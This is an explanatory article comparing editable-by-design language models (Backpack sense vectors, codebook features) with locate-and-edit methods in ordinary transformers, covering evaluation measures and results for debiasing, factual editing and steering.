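# Language models designed to be edited, compared with locating and editing behaviour in ordinary transformers

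## What it means to edit a language model, and three views on how

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. It reproduces what that writing contained, including outdated facts, stereotypes about groups of people and abusive language. Model editing means changing one such behaviour without altering the rest of the model or repeating the training. One approach is to make a model editable by design, by building it from the start with parts that a person can inspect and adjust. Another, called locate-and-edit, is to look for the place in an ordinary trained model that seems to produce the behaviour and make the change there. Some researchers think neither is worth the trouble, because a good prompt or some further training is usually enough.

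### Inside an ordinary model

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A dense transformer is one that was not trained to have readable or editable internal parts. Transformers split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), look up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats each token's vector as a running total, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds a result computed from the total so far.

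Each layer adds twice. Its attention sublayer gathers information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "Kenya" in "the capital of Kenya" comes to hold something about capitals too. Its MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron) handles each token's vector on its own. An MLP consists of many neurons. Each fires more or less strongly depending on the pattern in the vector, and adds an output vector of its own in proportion:

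MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ

Here n is how strongly a neuron fires and w is the vector it adds.

After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last token's total into one score for every token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Since the layers only ever add to the stream, the logits split into a sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

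logits = U(token vector) + sum of U(attention outputs) + sum of U(MLP outputs)

where U is the unembedding. Anyone with access to the model can therefore work out how much a particular MLP directly raised the score of "Nairobi".

A transformer has no obvious place where it stores the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. Each layer adds to a running sum, and what it adds depends on what earlier layers added. An MLP in layer 20 responds to a vector that nineteen layers have already altered, so a change in layer 5 also changes what the later layers add. Individual neurons also seldom represent a single recognisable concept.

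In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used very small networks to show how features can come to share neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the colour red. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbours. Pushing the network's state along one of the five directions also changes the readings of the other four.

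Interference shrinks in larger spaces, which have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The counting argument does carry over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that a model with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features.

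A bias is as hard to locate in a language model as a fact. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prompt "The CEO believes that", after which a model may favour "he" over "she". Replacing "CEO" with "nurse" reverses the preference, so the bias appears to come from that one word. But by the time a dense transformer scores the pronoun, its layers have mixed the word with the rest of the sentence, and an intervention that balances the pronouns in this sentence can have a different effect in the next.

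### What an editor changes, and for what purpose

A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds or removes a direction in the model's internal vectors while it runs. For example, a vector h becomes h + αw, where w might be a direction for politeness and α sets the strength. Setting α to zero restores the original model. Some models instead have parts built to be edited, and the edit depends on the design. A Backpack stores several fixed "sense vectors" for each token and predicts with weighted sums of them, so an editor can shrink the one that carries a gender association. In a model with codebook features, a few vectors from a fixed list, called codes, replace a layer's activation at each step, and an editor can switch a code on or off. A concept bottleneck model passes its predictions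 through units tied to named, human-understandable concepts, and an editor can turn one of those units down.

Four tasks recur in the research. Debiasing might make a model as likely to continue "The nurse said" with "he" as with "she". A typical detoxification task is to make the model continue an angry forum comment without adding slurs or threats. Factual editing might update a model to name a company's new chief executive after the old one is replaced. Steering pushes the model's output towards a topic or manner, as when a shop wants its assistant to answer formally whatever the customer's tone.

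*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) expresses each target as a different loss, a quantity that the edit should make small. For a fact, the loss is −log p(right answer), which falls as the answer becomes more probable. For a stereotype, it is log p(stereotyped word), which falls as the word becomes less probable. For the nurse example, it is |log p(he) − log p(she)|, which is zero whenever the two pronouns are equally likely, whether their shared probability is high or low.

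### How to tell whether an edit worked

Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt it was made for. Generalisation is whether it also works on paraphrases and in longer, more natural texts. Locality, also called specificity, is whether everything the edit should not touch stays the same. Hard negatives are the most demanding texts for checking locality because they are similar to the edited case but outside the edit's scope. Text quality is whether the model still writes fluent, sensible prose.

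Suppose, purely as an exercise, that an editor wants a model to believe that the capital of Kenya is Mombasa instead of Nairobi. An edit that merely ties the words "capital of" and "Kenya" to "Mombasa" could behave like this:

| Measure | Prompt | A sound edit | The crude edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The capital of Kenya is | Mombasa | Mombasa |
| Generalisation | A travel article ending "we flew on to the Kenyan seat of government," | Mombasa | Nairobi |
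| Locality | The capital of Uganda is | Kampala | Mombasa |
| Hard negative | The city in Kenya on the shore of Lake Victoria is | Kisumu | Mombasa |
| Text quality | Write a paragraph about Kenya | Readable prose | "Mombasa" over and over |

An edit that succeeds on the edited prompt can still fail on paraphrases or damage neighbouring facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a small amount of chosen text, in this case single false facts. The new answer became more probable than the old one on the edited prompt in every case, and on 96.6% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the false one only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0% before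 the edit. When the researchers limited how far the weights could move, the score on neighbouring subjects was 78.6%, but the edit carried over to only 47.9% of paraphrases. Efficacy was above 99% in both cases, so it did not distinguish the two methods.

The choice of test texts matters as much as the choice of measure. The question-answering set zsRE checks locality with a randomly drawn unrelated fact. On this test, every editor that Meng and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%. Plain fine-tuning looked harmless there, but it lowered the score on neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) uses a later, harsher variant of the neighbouring-subject test that puts the edit statement before the prompt, as in this example from *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*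 (2023): "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

Researchers also differ in how strictly they test efficacy. In their main test, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives Mombasa 3% and Nairobi 2% passes, though it would rarely produce either. For capitals, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues require at least 20% of the probability on the right city, and they test only on texts more complex than the single training sentence. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, make the model generate its whole answer unaided. The usual shortcut, teacher forcing, supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step, which makes the edit look more successful than it is.

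He, Song and Sun add a measure called portability for what follows from the new fact: other names for the same thing, the relation in reverse, and questions that need a further step of reasoning. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts logical consequences as part of generality, so a good generalisation score may cover much less in one paper than in another.

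Text quality is the measure most likely to miss damage. Meng and colleagues compute how varied the word pairs and triples in the output are, a score that drops when a model repeats itself. This detects severe repetition, as when one editor they tested, asked to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, produced a sentence that trailed off into "medicine medicine medicine". It can miss subtler losses of fluency. Their own method and the restricted fine-tuning scored almost the same on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4), but 15 volunteers who compared texts from the two found those from Meng and colleagues' method somewhat less fluent. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues instead set a limit on damage in advance, rejecting any edited model whose average prediction error on general text has risen by more than a tiny set fraction.

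A single score for steering has to reflect both the intended effect and the side effects. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any grade makes the overall score zero, so a nonsensical response that names the Golden Gate Bridge in every line scores zero despite getting 2 for the concept.

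Four test sets come up again and again in this research:

- CounterFact holds 21,919 false facts for insertion, each with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects; Meng and colleagues built it.
- StereoSet pairs social groups with stereotyped attributes, in sentences that show whether a model favours the stereotype.
- WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, some in line with gender stereotypes and some against them, and checks whom a model takes the pronoun to mean.
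- RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from the web; researchers let a model continue each one and score the continuation for toxicity.

### Three views on how to do it

Those who would build the edit point into the model start from the CEO sentence. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues want a change made once, outside any particular context, to have predictable effects in every context, and they argue that a dense transformer has no suitable place to make one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues make the same case against the tools used to inspect finished models. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors) can show that some information is present, but not that the model uses it. They instead train the model to make its predictions through human-readable concepts, so that suppressing a concept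 is a simple edit. The standing objection is that such models perform worse, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a January 2026 survey, reports that they typically trail ordinary models on large, complex tasks. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, reply with their own figures that the loss stays small and fixed as models grow, and that their eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times the computing power.

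Meng and colleagues favour locating the behaviour in the finished model. They report that factual associations in GPT models "correspond to localized, directly-editable computations", found mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They deliberately garble a fact, find the internal states whose restoration brings it back, and rewrite the weights at that spot. If the new fact holds across different wordings and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged, that supports their claim about where the fact was stored. They offered the method, which changed one fact at a time, as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. It appeals to others because it needs no special architecture, so it applies to models that people already use.

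People who would neither design models for editing nor locate and edit behaviour in ordinary ones tend to argue from results. He, Song and Sun tested ten editing methods and found that none did well on reliability (their word for efficacy), generalisation, locality and portability together. For small updates, they recommend leaving the weights alone, keeping new facts in a separate store, and adding the relevant one to the prompt. But *K-Edit* (2025) points out that a weight edit leaves the surrounding software unchanged, while a retrieval system changes how the model is used and may need a database and several model calls for one question. On steering, Wu and colleagues found on two Gemma models that prompting beat every other method and fine-tuning came second. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, contest part of that ranking. They say that sparse autoencoders, which split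 a model's internal vectors into many separate features, can come close to one of the fine-tuning baselines in Wu and colleagues' benchmark when researchers use labelled examples to pick the features.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for ordinary training in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They say fine-tuning looked weak in earlier comparisons because researchers trained the model on each fact until it had learned it before starting the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Training on the whole set repeatedly, in batches, removes most of the problem. But they still search for the right place to edit. Their method changes only part of the model, which they chose by fine-tuning 160 different locations in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and repeating the search on two other models.

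## Backpack sense vectors and codebook features

Backpacks and codebook models are meant to spare the editor a search like the one Yang and colleagues ran, because their architecture sends predictions through separate pieces that a person can examine one at a time. The models train on ordinary text, without labels for what each piece should mean, and researchers look afterwards at what each piece does. This avoids the work of labelling data, but it doesn't guarantee that a piece for gender, or for anything else an editor cares about, will form.

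### How a Backpack makes a prediction

Hewitt and colleagues chose the name Backpack because a backpack is a more orderly kind of bag. Older "bag of words" models predicted a word by averaging the vectors of the surrounding words, ignoring their order. A Backpack also predicts from a sum of word vectors, but it weights them using the whole sequence, including word order.

Each token x in the vocabulary has k sense vectors, C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ. In most of the experiments k is 16. These vectors are the same in every sentence, so "bank" brings the same sixteen to a text about rivers and to a text about loans. To predict the token after position i, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far and turns the total into logits:

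o(i) = sum over tokens j and senses ℓ of α(ℓ, i, j) × C(xⱼ)ℓ

logits(i) = Eᵀ o(i)

E is the matrix of token embeddings, and here it does the job of the unembedding. The weights α come from an ordinary transformer that reads the sequence and produces an internal vector h for each position. One last attention step for each sense turns those vectors into weights:

α(ℓ) = softmax(h K(ℓ)ᵀ Q(ℓ) hᵀ)

K and Q are learned matrices. The softmax makes every weight non-negative and, for each sense, makes the weights on the tokens so far sum to one. The context determines how much each sense counts, but not which words the sense favours, since that depends only on Eᵀ C(x)ℓ. Such a model is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities before the final normalisation are a weighted sum of the senses' contributions.

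A small feed-forward network produces the sense vectors by expanding each token's embedding into k vectors. After training, anyone can compute them once, store them in a table and edit the table. An edit there leaves α as it was, because the transformer that computes α takes the token embeddings as its input and receives nothing from the sense vectors. If an editor adds a vector Δ to sense ℓ of token x, the logits at position i change by

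Eᵀ Δ × (the sum of α(ℓ, i, j) over the positions j where x occurs)

The first factor has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and does not depend on the context, so the editor can calculate it before running the model on any text. The second is a single number, zero or larger. So in every context the edit raises the scores of the same words and lowers the scores of the same others, in the same proportions, and only the size of the change varies. The editor can't calculate this in advance for a dense transformer, because the edit changes what its later layers compute. Even in a Backpack, the guarantee covers only one prediction from a fixed text, because the weights for later words change once the edited model writes something different.

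If one sense of "CEO" scores "he" 4 points above "she" and has a weight of 0.3 in the sentence "The CEO believes that", it adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the log-odds of "he" against "she". This multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Setting the sense to zero removes exactly that factor, while halving it leaves 0.6, a factor of about 1.8. In another sentence the weight might be 0.1, so the sense would add 0.4, a factor of about 1.5, and setting it to zero would remove that too. If the sentence also mentions the CEO's beard, whatever "beard" contributes to "he" stays in place.

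A sense rarely affects only two words. Hewitt and colleagues list the words that one sense of "nurse" promotes most, and "professional" ranks slightly above "She". Zeroing that sense to balance the pronouns also makes "professional" less likely after "nurse", though an editor can see this from the list before making the change.

### What the senses come to hold

A word's sense vectors capture different ways in which it helps to predict what follows, rather than its dictionary senses. For "science", one favours "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". Vectors with the same number play fairly consistent roles across the vocabulary. Sense 3 tends to hold likely next fragments ("pizza" to "cutter", "interest" to "rate"), sense 7 the associations of proper names ("Messi" to "Argentina" and "Barcelona"), and sense 12 related words in general. Hewitt and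 colleagues suspect that the roles are consistent because one shared network produces every token's senses.

A comparison with human ratings of word similarity tested whether the pattern went beyond hand-picked words. On three of four standard test sets, sense 12 alone agreed with the ratings better than the word embeddings of GPT-J, a model 35 times the size. On SimLex-999, for example, the correlation was 0.522 for sense 12 and 0.492 for GPT-J's embeddings. Using more senses per token improved prediction. In a smaller Backpack, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), fell from about 38.5 with one sense to 26.0 with 16 and 24 with 64.

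A sense vector is still hard to read in full, because it gives a score to every word in the vocabulary and a list of its top five words leaves out nearly all of them. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, "but we believe no architecture is."

### What a Backpack costs

The largest Backpack model has 170 million parameters. A 124-million-parameter transformer computes the weights on the sense vectors, and almost all the remaining parameters belong to the sense vectors themselves. After training on about 52 billion tokens of web text, the Backpack reached a perplexity of 20.1 on held-out text, compared with 20.2 for a plain 124-million-parameter transformer trained the same way. The Backpack therefore needed about 37% more parameters to reach nearly the same perplexity, and it took 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at guessing the last word of a long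 passage (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse at telling grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones (76.3% against 81.9%). Each figure comes from a single trained model.

The Backpack's disadvantage in perplexity looks larger when the transformer has the same number of parameters. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) trained a Backpack and a transformer on Wikipedia text, each with about 70 million parameters, and the Backpack's perplexity was 24.60 against the transformer's 21.09. At 350 million parameters on web text, it was 20.48 against 18.02. With the same number of parameters, the transformer can have more layers, which explains most of the gap. A transformer with only as many layers as the one inside the 70-million-parameter Backpack reached 23.38.

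According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), sums of fixed vectors may also be too limited when senses interact in ways that a sum cannot express. Hewitt and colleagues had often heard this concern, usually about negation, and replied that a good enough weighting network can shift its weights when it detects a "not". To measure the limitation, Skianis and colleagues added a nonlinear step after the sum in a Backpack with an improved weighting rule. This closed only 18% of its gap to the transformer, and it removed the exactness that makes the design attractive. A sense's calculated contribution typically differed by more than 40% from the change they measured when they removed the sense. In the Backpacks without the extra step, the two agreed to within rounding error.

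### Three tests of control

Hewitt and colleagues tried the edit points on three tasks. The comparisons are uneven, and the baselines matter as much as the scores.

In the topic test, the model wrote about one of 17 subjects, such as sports or food. The researchers ranked all the sense vectors by how strongly they favour the words of the subject's label, multiplied the weights of the top ones by up to 3.3, and reduced this boost as the text took up the subject. For comparison, they steered their 124M transformer with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a slower method that uses gradients to adjust the model's internal vectors at every step. A separate classifier judged whether each text was on topic, and the MAUVE score measured how closely the whole set of texts resembled human writing (1 is best).

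Without steering, the classifier found 7% of the texts on topic. At a moderate setting, the rate was about the same for the Backpack (24.3%) and PPLM (23.9%), but the Backpack's text was better, with a MAUVE score of 0.90 against 0.81. At stronger settings the gap in quality grew. The Backpack reached 35.3% with a MAUVE score of 0.83, while PPLM reached 37.7% with a score of 0.41, partly by repeating the topic words, which made up 12.3% of its tokens. Steering with sense weights therefore reduced text quality less than PPLM did, though even at full strength nearly two thirds of the Backpack's texts missed the topic.

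The gender test began with a lucky find. While inspecting the model, the researchers noticed that sense 10 of many profession words carries the gender stereotype. For "nurse" it raises "She" and lowers "himself", and for "developer" it strongly lowers "She" and "herself". They put 40 profession nouns into 13 sentence openings like "My CEO said that" and computed

bias ratio = average of max( p(he)/p(she), p(she)/p(he) )

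An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1, and the unedited Backpack had a ratio of 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the profession words lowered it to 2.88. Removing the best fraction of sense 10 for each profession, which the researchers fitted on five other sentence openings, lowered it to 2.16. They report reductions of 44% and 65%, which are shares of the excess over 1 (1.46 and 2.18 out of 3.34). The full ratio fell by about a third with the first edit and about half with the second.

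The transformer they compared it with started at 7.02 and fell only to 6.72, which removed 5% of the excess. They edited it with a 2016 technique for static word vectors, which takes the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removes that direction from the embedding of "nurse". The layers above can still add gender associations that they learned for nurses, and the edit does not change those layers. They did not try fine-tuning, and they did not run ROME, which Meng and colleagues had published the year before, or its successor MEMIT, although they cite both. The 65% reduction shows that the Backpack edit has a substantial effect, but the 5% is little evidence of what an editor could achieve in a transformer. The Backpack was also less biased before the edit, which the researchers could not explain well, and they did not report whether the edit raised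 its perplexity.

The third test changed a fact of sorts, the association between MacBooks and Apple, so that "MacBook" would call up HP. Let r be the embedding of "Apple" and a the embedding of "HP". The edit replaces every sense vector C of "MacBook" with

C′ = C + (C·r / |r|²) × (a/φ − r), where φ = |a|² / |r|²

The fraction C·r / |r|² measures how much of the sense points towards "Apple". Subtracting that multiple of r takes the Apple component out. The term a/φ then puts an HP component in, and φ corrects for the different lengths of the two embeddings. Suppose a sense scores "Apple" at 5. After the edit it scores "Apple" at 0 and "HP" 5 points higher than before, apart from any overlap between the two embeddings. Senses of "MacBook" that have nothing to do with Apple have C·r near zero and hardly change. (The formula as Hewitt and colleagues print it divides by the squared length of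 one of Apple's sense vectors instead of |r|². That looks like a slip, because the Apple component would then not cancel.)

For this edit they show only samples. In one, a text that opens with the MacBook goes on to say that "HP introduced the Hyper 212 in 2014". In another, the football player Tom Brady has moved from the Patriots to the Colts. The samples reflect the intended changes, but nobody measured how often the edit held or tested it on paraphrases or neighbouring facts. The design also implies that the edit applies only to the token "MacBook", so a passage that refers to the machine only as "the company's thinnest laptop" does not trigger it. The edit also does not work in reverse, because the senses of "HP" are unchanged and do not make "MacBook" more likely. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues later trained sense vectors on single example sentences and tested this approach against MEMIT.

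### When one word is several tokens

Edits to sense vectors suit English because many English words are single tokens. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) treats each Chinese character as a token, so the name of a profession usually takes two tokens. The paper's 134M-parameter Backpack had a perplexity of 9.18, close to the 8.87 of a 104M-parameter transformer. The Backpack was harder to train because a batch of poor text could change the sense vectors so abruptly that training broke down.

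They repeated the gender test by removing a sense from one character of a profession word. The character 兵 ("arms"), for example, is half of 士兵 ("soldier"). Their bias ratios for the four words in their results were:

| Word | Transformer | Transformer, embedding projected | Backpack | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 70.32 | 55.55 | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
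| Police | 20.93 | 20.47 | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor | 6.58 | 6.19 | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher | 2.45 | 2.40 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

The edit reduces bias most for the most biased words, but "soldier" is still very biased, with a ratio of 21. The row for "teacher" is hard to interpret because the table lists 会 as the edited character, and 会 does not occur in 教师, the Chinese word it gives for teacher. Finding the right sense was also less straightforward than in English. Comparing the pronouns' own sense vectors suggested that sense 3 was the most gendered, but reducing it helped only with "police". Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Sun and Hewitt suspect that gender information in such a small model remains spread over several senses, which would be a problem for an editor who relies on it being in one.

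Their other test relies on how Chinese builds words. The word for "beach", 沙滩, joins a character for sand to one for shore. Multiplying the sense vectors of the sand character by four, while keeping the word's total contribution constant, made the character for "particle" 1.74 times as likely to follow, "castle" 1.42 times and "sea" only 0.62 times. Boosting the shore character instead made "sea" 1.24 times as likely and "bask" 1.48 times. An editor can choose which part of a word's meaning influences the text that follows. This control is not available for names and loanwords that use characters only for their sound.

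### Bigger Backpacks, and attempts to convert existing models

In 2023, researchers did not know whether Backpacks would work well at larger sizes. The largest trained since then appear to be the 350M-parameter models of Skianis and colleagues, which are about twice the size of the original and much smaller than the models people use today.

Their main aim was to lower the cost by allowing negative weights. An ordinary Backpack can ignore the river sense of "bank" in a sentence about loans, but it cannot subtract it. Theirs, a "differential" Backpack, computes each weight as the difference between two softmax terms:

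α(ℓ) = softmax₁ − λ(ℓ) × softmax₂

where λ is a strength that the model learns for each sense. In a financial sentence, the weight on the river sense of "bank" fell to −0.50. The change closed 31% of the perplexity gap to the transformer at 70 million parameters and 21% at 350 million.

Negative weights, however, change what an edit to a sense vector does. The edit still changes the logits by a fixed pattern times the sense's weight, but that weight can now be negative. In the differential model, every sense takes both signs, depending on the context. If an editor weakens a sense's preference for "he", the model becomes less likely to write "he" where the weight is positive and more likely to write it where the weight is negative. The reason for wanting a Backpack was that a single edit would push the same way everywhere, and this is no longer true. For their gender test, Skianis and colleagues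 changed the weights while the model ran and left the sense vectors alone.

That test also measures side effects, which were not measured for the original design in 2023. The researchers put 20 profession nouns into six sentence templates and used the output formula, rather than inspection by eye, to find each noun's most gendered sense. They then either removed that sense or suppressed it, meaning they forced its weight to be negative. Bias here is the average of |log p(he) − log p(she)|. The figures in brackets show how far the probabilities of all the other words moved (a KL divergence, where 0 means no change).

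| Size | Model | No edit | Sense removed | Sense suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Ordinary Backpack | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| 70M | Differential Backpack | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| 170M | Ordinary Backpack | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| 170M | Differential Backpack | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| 350M | Ordinary Backpack | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
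| 350M | Differential Backpack | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

Removing a sense from the ordinary Backpack lowered bias by 14%, 31% and 25% at the three sizes. At 350M, the typical preference fell from about 3.6:1 to 2.6:1. The edits changed perplexity on general text by less than 0.004, so they barely affected unrelated text. The 2023 result therefore holds in newly trained models, though the effect is moderate. Suppression reduced bias more in the differential model at the two larger sizes, but that model started out more biased, and at 350M it still ended up slightly more biased than the ordinary one. The test used only one trained model of each kind at each size, and the researchers cannot explain why the ordinary Backpack was more efficient at 70M. They did not include a transformer with a comparable edit.

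Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried to turn an existing dense transformer, the small open model SmolLM2-360M, into a Backpack. They gave it sense vectors and a Backpack output and trained it further in several ways, including one that kept the original layers frozen. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, and its recall of facts fell to less than half. They attribute this to the shape of the model's final internal vectors. Thirty-two directions, one for each sense vector they used, capture only 84.9% of the variation in those vectors, and capturing 95% takes 287. They add that this explains the failure but does not prove that conversion is impossible.

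What did work was to put a sense pathway beside the frozen model:

logits = (B + g × M) Wᵀ

B is the original model's final vector, M is a Backpack-style weighted sum of sense vectors, W is the original output matrix, and g is a gate that starts at zero. With the pathway trained, perplexity was 25.09 and factual recall was slightly above the original model's. To test control, Cruz and Aji boosted one sense of a word by a factor of 1.2 in 5,161 sentences and checked whether substitutes that human annotators had suggested for that word became more likely. When a rule without access to the annotators' answers chose the sense, the substitutes became more likely in 89.8% of cases. But the average gain was about 0.1% in relative probability, so the edit was very local and very weak. Setting a sense in M to zero also removes only what the added pathway contributed, so any bias or fact the original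 model expresses through B remains. The pathway can push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, but it does not show where existing behaviour is located.

### Codebook features

A method from the same year starts from a finished transformer and changes how its layers pass on information. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, insert a list of learned vectors, the codebook, after the attention heads or the MLP of every layer. A codebook typically has 10,000 vectors, or codes. When the layer produces an activation a, the model works out the cosine similarity between a and each code c,

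sim(a, c) = a·c / (|a| |c|)

picks the k codes with the highest similarity, and passes on their sum in place of a. Nothing else about a gets through.

A two-dimensional example shows how severe this is. Let a = (3, 1), let the codes be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and let k = 2. The cosine similarities are about 0.95, 0.32, 0.89 and −0.95, so the model picks (1, 0) and (1, 1) and passes on their sum, (2, 1). An activation of (30, 10) would give the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length. In a real layer with 1,024 dimensions, an ordinary activation can hold 16,384 bits, whereas a choice of 8 codes out of 10,000 holds 91.

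The design makes each feature either present or absent, and a code that is off contributes exactly zero. In a dense layer, it can be unclear whether a neuron firing at 0.52 means the feature is present, and many small values can carry information unnoticed. The drawback of codes is that the model needs several of them to represent degrees, such as mildly or extremely positive sentiment.

Training starts from a pretrained model, which is cheaper than starting from nothing, and updates the model and the codes together. The loss has two parts:

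L = L_LM + λ × L_MSE

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_MSE is the mean squared distance between the activation and the sum of the chosen codes, and λ is 1. Without the distance term the codes can keep growing, since their length has no effect on which ones the model picks. The gradient of the distance term updates only the codes, because letting it change the activations damaged the model.

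A small change in the activation a usually leaves the same top k codes selected, so the output does not change and training has no gradient to follow. Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, a standard method that passes the gradient back to a as if the selection step were not there. Training updates only the codes that the model picked.

When the researchers froze the original 410M model and trained only the codes, it predicted the next token correctly 31.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when they trained both. Because the model itself is trained too, the editor works on a new model that behaves much like the original, and can't be certain that what a code does in the new model also holds for the original.

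### The state-machine test

Judging whether codes match real features requires a task whose features are known. Tamkin and colleagues built such a task from a state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. They trained a four-layer transformer on the resulting strings of digits, and it must infer the current state to predict the next one. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, so giving every state its own neuron would leave just 28 for anything else. The model might also track 686 combinations of a state and a following digit.

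The analysed model had one active code in each codebook, and particular codes in its MLP layers became active for particular states. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron, set to catch the same share of cases, had an average precision of 70.5%. Replacing the state codes in the MLP layers with those of another state while the model ran moved the prediction almost entirely to the other state's successors, on average over 500 random swaps. Replacing the codes in only one MLP layer had much less effect, so even in this model the state was not stored in a single place.

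Individual neurons are a weak baseline for the codes. If the model stores its features in superposition, no single neuron should detect a state well, so a direction found with a probe would have been a fairer comparison. The model with the clean codes also performed poorly, with only 63.65% of its generated moves valid, against 96.77% for the same transformer without codebooks. Allowing 128 active codes raised the figure to 95.82%, but swapping a single code would then no longer determine which state the model is in.

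### Codebooks in language models

The largest codebook model is a 410M-parameter transformer fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Without codebooks, it had a loss of 2.41 and predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time. With codebooks on the attention heads and 8 active codes in each, the loss was 2.74 and accuracy was 46.7%. A plain 160M-parameter model did about as well (2.72 and 46.75%), so making the states readable lowered performance about as much as removing 60% of the parameters. With 64 active codes, the loss was 2.55. The codebook version generated 7.2 tokens a second, compared with 14.8 without codebooks, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

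For steering, the researchers used the attention model with 8 active codes. To find codes for a topic, they kept those active on more than half the tokens of some text, read the passages, and chose the codes whose passages clearly belonged together. They then switched the chosen codes on at every token. The topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in one version and all eight in the other. The percentages are the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

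| Topic | No steering | One of eight codes replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, replacing one code raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100% and of dragons from 2.5% to 65%. The steered texts often introduce the topic gradually. One that begins "The war was fought" turns into a video game review within the same sentence.

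A text counted as being about video games if it contained the word "game", and as being about film if it contained "film", "media" or one of a few other words. A text that used "football" at random would therefore count as being about football. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts for each. Tamkin and colleagues did not score the fluency of the steered texts, and they describe those from the story model as often incoherent. The success rates might be quite different under the scoring rule that Wu and colleagues later used for steering, which gives zero to any response that fails on fluency.

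These edits also lack the Backpack's guarantee, because no formula gives their result in advance. A swapped code enters the running total in the middle of the network, and later layers respond to it and may pick different codes. The editor therefore has to try a code to learn what it does. The swaps worked in the state machine and, by the loose measure above, in topic steering.

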